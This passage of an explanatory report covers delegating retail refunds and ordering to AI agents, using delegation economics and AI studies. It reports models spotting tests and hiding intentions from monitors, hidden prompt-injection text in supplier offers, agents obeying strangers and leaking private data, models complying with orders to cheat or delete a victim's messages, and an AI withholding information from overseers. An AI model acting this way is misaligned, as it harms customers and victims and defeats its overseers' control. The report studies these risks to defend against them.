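A track record is evidence about how one model does one job under particular conditions. When the model, the job or the conditions change, past decisions become weaker evidence of how well the AI will decide in future, and sometimes they are no evidence at all.

#### A new version of the model

A new version may be better on average and still fail on orders that the old one handled well. The retailer can avoid starting over by running the new version on 1,000 past orders and comparing its choices with the old version's. If they differ on 20, experienced staff can judge those 20 in an afternoon. This won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, or problems that arise only when the new version handles live orders. The retailer's contract with the vendor should also forbid changes to the model without notice, because otherwise the retailer cannot know which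 version's record each decision belongs to.

#### A new task

People expect an AI that does a difficult job well to do an easier one well too, which is usually a sound way to judge a colleague. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with school mathematics problems and ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still predicted that it would do worse on problems people found hard.

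In a second experiment, each participant made 60 choices between a person and the AI and saw the result every time. The AI was right 66% of the time on easy and hard problems alike. People were right on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the researchers gave the AI a name and other humanlike features, 55% of participants learned to use it only for hard problems and 34% used it for everything. When they presented it as a "black box", the shares were 73% and 15%. The groups had fewer than 60 people each and the AI is now very old, but the mistake comes from how people reason about AI, which a better model does not correct.

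Trust in an AI also carries over between tasks with no obvious connection. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. When someone's estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. As they saw how the AI performed, people revised their estimates at about half the rate Bayes' rule implies. A director impressed by the AI's handling of refunds may therefore trust it too much with contracts and, with only 120 contracts a year, take a long time to correct the mistake.

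#### A hostile environment

Fraudsters look for weaknesses in an AI that ordinary customers come across only by chance. Suppose the AI wrongly pays any refund request that includes a certain kind of altered receipt, and one ordinary request in 10,000 happens to look like that. A trial of 300 requests has a 3% chance of including one. Once a group of fraudsters discovers the weakness and submits 100 such requests a day, the AI wrongly pays 2.4% of all requests, at a cost of $3,000 a day, even though neither the AI nor the returns policy has changed. Before widening the AI's authority over payments, the retailer should pay people to try to cheat the AI. It should also keep a daily limit on total refunds afterwards.

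#### A model that recognises a test

A record is also misleading if the AI behaves differently when it believes someone is checking. Researchers have found that some AI models can often tell a test from real use, and that models can learn to hide their intentions from monitors that read their reasoning. Both findings make good test results less reassuring, though neither shows that a given model behaves worse when unobserved.

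Staged authority is vulnerable to this because the AI gains its authority while people check everything. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of orders when it expects a review and in 5% when it does not. It has a 74% chance of completing a trial of 300 reviewed orders without a serious error. The retailer should therefore give the agent the same instructions and tools at every stage, and these should not indicate whether a person will approve the order. The retailer should also choose which orders to review after the agent has made them, and compare their error rate with the trial's.

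### When to take authority back

The retailer should decide in advance what will make it withdraw authority, because a manager who has come to rely on the AI will find reasons to wait. For example, if the AI gets 2% of refunds wrong, the retailer can expect to find about 10 errors a week with the daily sample of 100 and reviewers who catch 70% of errors. If it sets an alarm at 20 errors a week, the alarm will go off by chance about once in seven years, but if the error rate rises to 7%, it will almost certainly go off within a week.

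That alarm should lead to an investigation and a lower refund limit, but not necessarily to withdrawal. Even at a 7% error rate, the AI costs $2.15 per refund without review, against $2.40 for shop staff. Staff become cheaper only once the AI's error rate passes 7.8%, when reviewers would find about 38 errors a week. The retailer might withdraw the AI at a lower error rate to protect customers from wrong refusals, which these costs leave out.

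Counting errors is too slow a way to respond to the most serious ones. One error in 300 decisions raises the upper bound on the error rate only from 1.0% to 1.6%, but if that error was an order for recalled food, the retailer should stop the AI from ordering food until it knows the cause. The retailer should judge errors by their cost and cause, not by how strange they look. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed people equally useless answers, some of which seemed to misunderstand the question less reasonably than others. Of the people who saw the less reasonable answers, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. An AI that orders sunscreen in December may alarm managers more than one that orders slightly too much fish every day, although the extra fish costs more.

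A trigger is useful only if someone can act on it. At 4,000 refunds over a 12-hour day, the retailer's AI pays out $10,000 an hour, so a fault that approves every request gets expensive before a committee can meet. One named person on each shift should have the right to stop the agent without asking anyone. That person should cut off the agent's access to the payment system, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent complies. The firm should practise the shutdown and find out which orders and payments it can still cancel afterwards.

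In Utah, the medical experts could not withdraw the AI's authority. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter that it had learned of the state's agreement with Doctronic only after it was made. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The pilot's reported incidents posed at most a minor-to-moderate risk to patients, so the board may have been too cautious. But a firm should decide before a dispute arises whether its experts can stop an AI or only ask someone else to.

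After withdrawing the AI's authority, the retailer can still have it record the decisions it would have made. Comparing these with what staff decide shows whether the fault is gone and gives the AI a way to regain its authority.

Withdrawal also requires people who can take over. Judging 4,000 refunds a day takes 200 staff hours, and if the shops have cut those hours, the retailer may have to keep using an AI it no longer trusts. Staff may also be out of practice. If their error rate rises from 3% to 5% as a result, their cost per refund goes up to $3.00, and the AI remains the cheaper choice until it errs 9.8% of the time. To test whether staff can take over, the retailer could switch the AI off in ten shops for one day a month, without warning, and measure how long the queues get and how many refunds the staff get wrong.

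## Assumptions about delegation that fail when the delegate is an AI

Economists developed their theories of delegation for people, and some of their assumptions about people don't hold for software. For example, if the retailer takes stock ordering away from a careless shop manager, the manager loses standing and perhaps a bonus, but an AI agent would lose nothing.

### A delegate with nothing to lose

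Most of these theories rely on pay, promotion and the threat of dismissal, which do not work on an AI agent. Any penalty therefore has to fall on someone else, such as the vendor, the employee who supervises the agent or the retailer.

The law is not yet clear on who that should be. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises how legal scholars apply the common law of agency, under which an agent's authorised acts bind the principal and the agent owes the principal loyalty. Liability depends on what the agent knew, the scope of its authority and who the principal was, all of which are hard to establish with an AI. The retailer should plan on answering for its AI's decisions, and agree in advance how much of any loss the vendor will bear.

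Penalising a supervisor for an AI's mistakes works only if the supervisor can prevent them. A planner who loses part of a bonus for every bad AI order, but has no time to read 200 orders a day, bears a risk they can't reduce. A sensible planner would ask for higher pay to compensate for that risk, or look for another job.

The vendor does respond to money, but the usual way of paying it can be a poor incentive. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) points out that the customer sees the result but not the work behind it, so a vendor that charges for computing has too little reason to put effort into that work. The paper studies contracts that instead pay the vendor a share of the result, and finds that the choice of model switches at a threshold share.

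Suppose a stronger model raises the value of a dairy contract from $50,000 to $52,000 and costs the vendor $60 more to run. The vendor recovers the $60 only if it receives at least 3% of the contract's value, because 3% of the extra $2,000 is $60. But the retailer would then pay 3% of the whole $52,000, or $1,560, which uses up most of the $2,000 gain unless the vendor accepts a lower fixed fee.

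A firm could also try to motivate the agent directly, for instance by telling it that another model will replace it if waste exceeds 3%. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, and that developers should measure this response rather than assume it. The retailer can test the threat by having the agent redo the same past orders with and without it and checking whether the orders change.

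The closest substitute for pay is the objective the firm gives the AI, and one result about pay also applies to it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs in which only some of the work can be measured. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so a fixed salary may be better. Likewise, if the retailer can measure full shelves but not a dairy's goodwill, a very strict shelf target may lead the AI to pester the dairy with daily changes, and a looser target could serve the firm better.

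### Gaps in the instructions

No contract covers every situation, because people cannot foresee everything, writing more clauses costs money, and a court can't enforce a clause about something it can't verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI objectives face much the same limits, so gaps in those objectives are normal even when the designers are careful.

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" compares a worker and a robot that each earn a reward for every box they carry across a room. One day a vase that nobody had mentioned stands in the way. The robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward counts against that. The worker walks around it. The worker knows from shared norms that the contract implicitly forbids breaking things, and has a reason to comply because breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing future work or feeling ashamed.

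Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI needs a way to consult norms outside its own objective. They doubt that designers could simply install a list of values, because the right action depends on the setting. For example, the boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred.

The robot in the example is guided only by its reward. Developers train current language models on an enormous amount of human writing and then on written principles, so these models would probably avoid the vase. Filling gaps in professional work is a harder test.

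Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine current models estimate a figure in a company's accounts for an auditor. In one case, the company had set aside $850,000 for unpaid bills, and the auditors expected $1.95 million. Management gave two reasons for the difference, each accounting for $550,000, but documented only one. Auditing standards accept only the documented reason, so the right figure was $1.4 million. The instructions did not include the standards or mention undocumented claims. Across six such cases, the models still reached the right figure in 371 of 432 attempts.

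Someone then told the AI that its estimate was too high or too low, without offering evidence. The table shows how often the models moved a correct estimate in the requested direction. It omits IBM's Granite, which had too few correct first estimates to be informative.

| Who objected | Six GPT-6 and Claude models: lower / higher | Gemma 4: lower / higher | Qwen3.8: lower / higher |
|---|---|---|---|
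| Audit partner (the boss) | 2% / 25% | 100% / 100% | 90% / 92% |
| Fellow auditor | 1% / 19% | 11% / 100% | 35% / 50% |
| Client's finance chief | 0% / 4% | 0% / 92% | 2% / 4% |

A lower estimate would make the client's profits look better, but almost no model lowered its estimate for the client. The standards are explicit that a client's opinion is not evidence. They are less definite about a partner's comments, and the models differed widely in how they responded to them. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimate for the partner in 2% of trials, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 50%.

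Current models can therefore fill some gaps from published norms without the backing of a court or an employer. This weakens Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's objection for accounting rules, but much less for a retailer's unwritten customs. If the firm never presses small dairies for lower prices but hasn't written this down, the AI can learn it only from past contracts. Wang tested only one kind of task under mild pressure, so the retailer should also test its own model on cases its written rules don't cover.

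Ordinary language also leaves the limits of authority vague. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) contrasts the precise permissions of traditional software with the instructions people give to agents. An instruction such as "Deal with the milk supplier" might or might not include permission to agree a new price.

An AI agent can break even a clear rule when the rule conflicts with its task. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) documents agents that broke compliance rules in a company setting where using a certified vendor conflicted with saving money. Software that shows the agent only certified vendors is more dependable than an instruction to use them.

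### Two hundred copies of one ordering agent

A firm with many human delegates can usually count on their mistakes being partly independent. If one shop's manager orders too little milk, the shop can borrow from a neighbour whose manager ordered enough. Fama and Jensen's separation of decision management from decision control also works better if the party controlling a decision does not make the same mistake as the party managing it.

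Suppose each of the 200 shops has a 1% chance of a bad order in any week. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 orders are bad in the same week is 0.01²⁰⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰. If all shops use copies of one AI and every error is shared, the chance is 1%. The middle column of the table shows the case in which 30% of the errors come from a shared cause, such as a misread holiday calendar.

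| | Independent errors | 30% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bad orders per week | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Weeks without a bad order | 13% | 24% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more in a week | 1 in 25,000 | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 200 are bad | 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰ | 0.3%, or once in 6 years | 1%, or once in 2 years |

If a bad order costs $2,000, the average loss is $4,000 a week in every column. With shared errors, the retailer usually loses nothing but occasionally loses $400,000 in one week. The true loss in such a week would probably be larger, because no neighbouring shop would have milk to lend and the dairy can't supply 200 shops at short notice. A year without bad orders would also prove little, since there is a 59% chance of one even when all errors are shared.

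#### How much real models share

Copies of one model tend to fail on the same tasks. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model both failed on 36.3% of their tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. The effect also appeared when neither agent saw the other's output.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to questions. The correlation *ρ* between two copies' errors was 0.70. They convert this into a number of independent forecasters with

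*N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*.

Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 200 would be hardly any better. Training models on people's preferences, which makes them more helpful, increased the correlation between their errors. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, so shared errors may be less common in stock ordering.

Buying from several vendors helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different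 companies. Newer models have the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 models, including GPT-5.5, and found that joint failures on mathematics problems were about twice as common as one would predict from how pairs of models fail.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports still higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but these figures need more caution. The paper measures an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, which can itself make the errors correlate. Two forecasters who sensibly put every coin toss at 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they shared no blind spot.

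#### What the retailer can do about it

The retailer could run half its shops on another vendor's model. If each model had a 1% error rate and their errors had a correlation of 0.40, all 200 orders would be bad in 0.4% of weeks instead of 1%, and exactly half would be bad in 1.2% of weeks. The second model would make the worst weeks less common but leave the average at two bad orders a week. If the second model were noticeably less accurate, it might not be worth using.

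A cheaper protection is to limit the whole chain's orders. Software can hold all 200 orders if their total differs from last week's by more than, say, 25%, even if each order is within its own shop's limit. The retailer can also test every change to the agents' instructions in ten shops first. Copies are easier to correct than people, because a single correction fixes all of them, whereas 200 managers with the same bad habit would each need retraining.

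### Outsiders who give the agent instructions

In a standard model of delegation, the delegate serves the principal's aims and its own. An AI agent may also act on the aims of anyone whose text it reads. For example, a dairy could include an instruction in its offer, invisible to human readers, for any AI reading it to rank that dairy first. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Agents may comply even when a stranger asks openly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails, and the agents complied with most of the requests. One agent treated a request to arrange a meeting with someone as suspicious and refused it, but disclosed that person's private email address in the process.

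Negotiation makes loyalty harder still. A chatbot normally serves the person it is talking to. As *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out, a purchasing agent has to protect its principal from the person it is talking to, who may flatter it, pressure it or invent a deadline. It also has to keep cooperating with its own side, so an agent that refuses every unusual request is not much use.

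A planted instruction can be expensive even if it rarely works. Take an ordering agent with an objective gap of 0.05 on the earlier scale, and suppose that planted text raises the gap to 0.6 in one order out of 100. The expected loss is

*0.99 × 0.05² + 0.01 × 0.6² = 0.0061*,

more than double the 0.0025 without the planted text.

The retailer can reduce the danger by using separate agents to read the offers and act on them. The first extracts prices and delivery dates into a fixed form, and the second compares the forms without ever seeing the original documents. A person should confirm any change to a supplier's bank details by calling a number already on file. If agents pass work to other agents, the retailer can adopt a rule from *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) that no agent may pass on more authority than it received.

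### The supplier's influence and the Pentagon dispute

A vendor also keeps some influence over the AI it supplies, because it may update the model and can forbid certain uses by contract. In 2026, a disagreement about that influence led to a court case between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the background from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused. In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

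On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon had ample support for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law. The dispute over authority is about whether a company outside the chain of command may limit what commanders do with its software.

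Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic argues the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) notes that a federal judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation of the company unlawful in August.

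The appeals ruling still stood on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

A written restriction is a smaller problem for an ordinary firm than a hidden change, because the firm can read the contract before it relies on the AI. The retailer's vendor might, for example, prohibit automated hiring decisions when the contract comes up for renewal. The retailer can prepare by keeping its instructions and test cases in a form that works with another vendor's model.

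The firm could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers, so that the vendor cannot alter or withdraw its copy. But Gemma and Qwen, which yielded to the audit partner nearly every time, are open-weight models. Switching to such a model for independence from the vendor may give the firm an agent that yields more easily to people inside the firm.

### Platforms that shut the agent out

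Theories of delegation generally assume that a principal can delegate any decision it is allowed to make itself. This assumption can fail online. For example, a wholesaler might let a buyer place orders on its website but bar software from placing them on the buyer's behalf.

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated agent use the account for them. The user remains the account holder, can revoke the delegation, and cannot give the agent more access than they have. Unlike a right to export one's data, a delegation right lets the agent work inside the account.

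A platform that can block agents at will may discourage useful investment. Suppose the retailer would have to spend $100,000 to adapt its agent to a wholesaler's website and would save $150,000 by doing so. Once the retailer has spent the money, the wholesaler can threaten to block the agent unless it gets half of the savings. The retailer would be left with $75,000, which is less than it spent. If it expects this, it will not invest, and a net gain of $50,000 is lost.

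Platforms also have good reasons to restrict agents, including preventing fraud and limiting the load on their systems. Zhang and Xu use two disputes to show that the case for restricting agents varies. In Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, a shopping agent mainly saves its user time. In the dispute between the messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, an agent would also read messages from people who never agreed to that.

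They propose certification as a middle course. If an agent met standards for authorisation, security and record-keeping, a platform could not refuse it merely for being automated, but the platform could still block agents that did not meet them. Their simulations favour this arrangement, but these are illustrations using chosen values, not estimates from real disputes. Until such rules exist, the retailer's supplier contracts should state that its agent may place orders.

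### Orders that a person would refuse

A subordinate's independence sometimes protects customers and the firm's owners, because a dishonest manager has to find someone willing to carry out a dishonest order. Economists tend to treat that independence as a problem.

Köbis and colleagues measured how much protection against cheating is lost when an AI replaces a human delegate. Participants wrote instructions for a delegate to report die rolls, where higher reports earned more money, or to declare income for a tax that went to charity. The researchers gave these instructions to people and to four AI models. When the instructions asked for full cheating, people obeyed roughly 25% to 40% of the time, even though obeying earned them more. The models obeyed about 95% of the time in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

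The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls at the end of the user's instructions. General reminders about honesty were much less effective for most models. A firm would therefore have to foresee each kind of cheating and ban it separately, which brings back the problem of incomplete instructions.

Replacing employees with an AI removes more possible refusals when an order needs many people to carry it out. Suppose a regional manager wants ten shops to reject valid refund requests. If each clerk independently has a 40% chance of obeying, all ten obey about once in 10,000 attempts. If one AI handles refunds for all ten shops, the manager needs only that AI to obey.

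The four models in that study are now old. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) tested 16 models in a fictional company whose chief executive has apparently harmed an employee who discovered fraud. The chief executive orders the AI to delete the employee's messages, including a call for help. The AI's instructions are to obey the chief executive and protect profits.

The models deleted messages in 105 of 160 runs. Seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large, did so every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten of its runs. Some models may have behaved better because they recognised the story as a test.

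Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested in both studies. It complied with 98% of the requests to cheat on die rolls in one, but never deleted the evidence in the other. Models may therefore refuse an obvious crime but still carry out petty dishonesty, which a retailer is more likely to encounter.

Wang's audit experiment suggests that current models do better in at least one respect. When the client's finance chief hinted that the auditor might get a job with the client, the models referred the matter to a more senior person in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 when the added remark was harmless. When the partner hinted at a promotion, the three GPT-6 models referred the matter upward in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. However, nobody in the experiment ordered the AI to do anything plainly dishonest, so it doesn't show how these models would respond to such an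 order.

Some legal scholars want developers to build AI agents that refuse to act illegally even when their principal orders it, to avoid creating what they call "AI henchmen". This would restore some of the protection that human subordinates provide. It would also give developers more influence over what their customers can do, which the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. The retailer can at least make refusals useful by having the AI's objections go to someone other than the manager who gave the order.

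### Which results survive

One reply to these problems is that the theory's terms need to change more than its mathematics does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that Jensen and Meckling's agency costs apply to AI because an AI agent's choices still diverge from the principal's, even without self-interest. The firm cannot fully specify its objective, so an agent told to resolve complaints quickly may close them without resolving them. The agent also acts on information that the principal never sees and might have rejected.

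Results that depend only on what the delegate chooses also apply when the delegate is an AI. An order that is $1,000 too high causes the same loss whether a manager wanted full shelves or an AI misread its target. Results that depend on the delegate's motives need a separate check.

| Result | What it relies on | With an AI delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a decision where poor information and differing aims cost least in total | Both costs exist | Holds |
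| Delegate if the objective gap is small compared with the principal's uncertainty, and cap the delegate's choices | The size of the gap | Holds, but planted text or a new model can change the gap overnight |
| Review a decision if an error would cost enough | Error and catch rates | Holds, but a checker with the same blind spots catches less |
| Strong rewards for measurable work harm other work | The delegate pursues what the firm measures | Holds for the AI's objective |
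| A biased adviser can give only vague advice | The adviser adjusts to how the principal uses the advice | Holds only if the AI adjusts too |
| Authority encourages initiative | Being overruled discourages effort | Usually fails for the AI, holds for the people around it |
| Pay and the threat of dismissal narrow the gap | The delegate has something to lose | Fails for the AI, may work on its vendor |

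The result about initiative might still apply to AI in a different form. Drawing on Aghion and Tirole's model, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a very capable AI pursuing its own objective could have a reason to withhold information from people who might overrule it. The retailer could check for this by having the agent report on the same orders twice, once with instructions that say a planner may cancel them and once with instructions that say nobody will, and comparing the reports.
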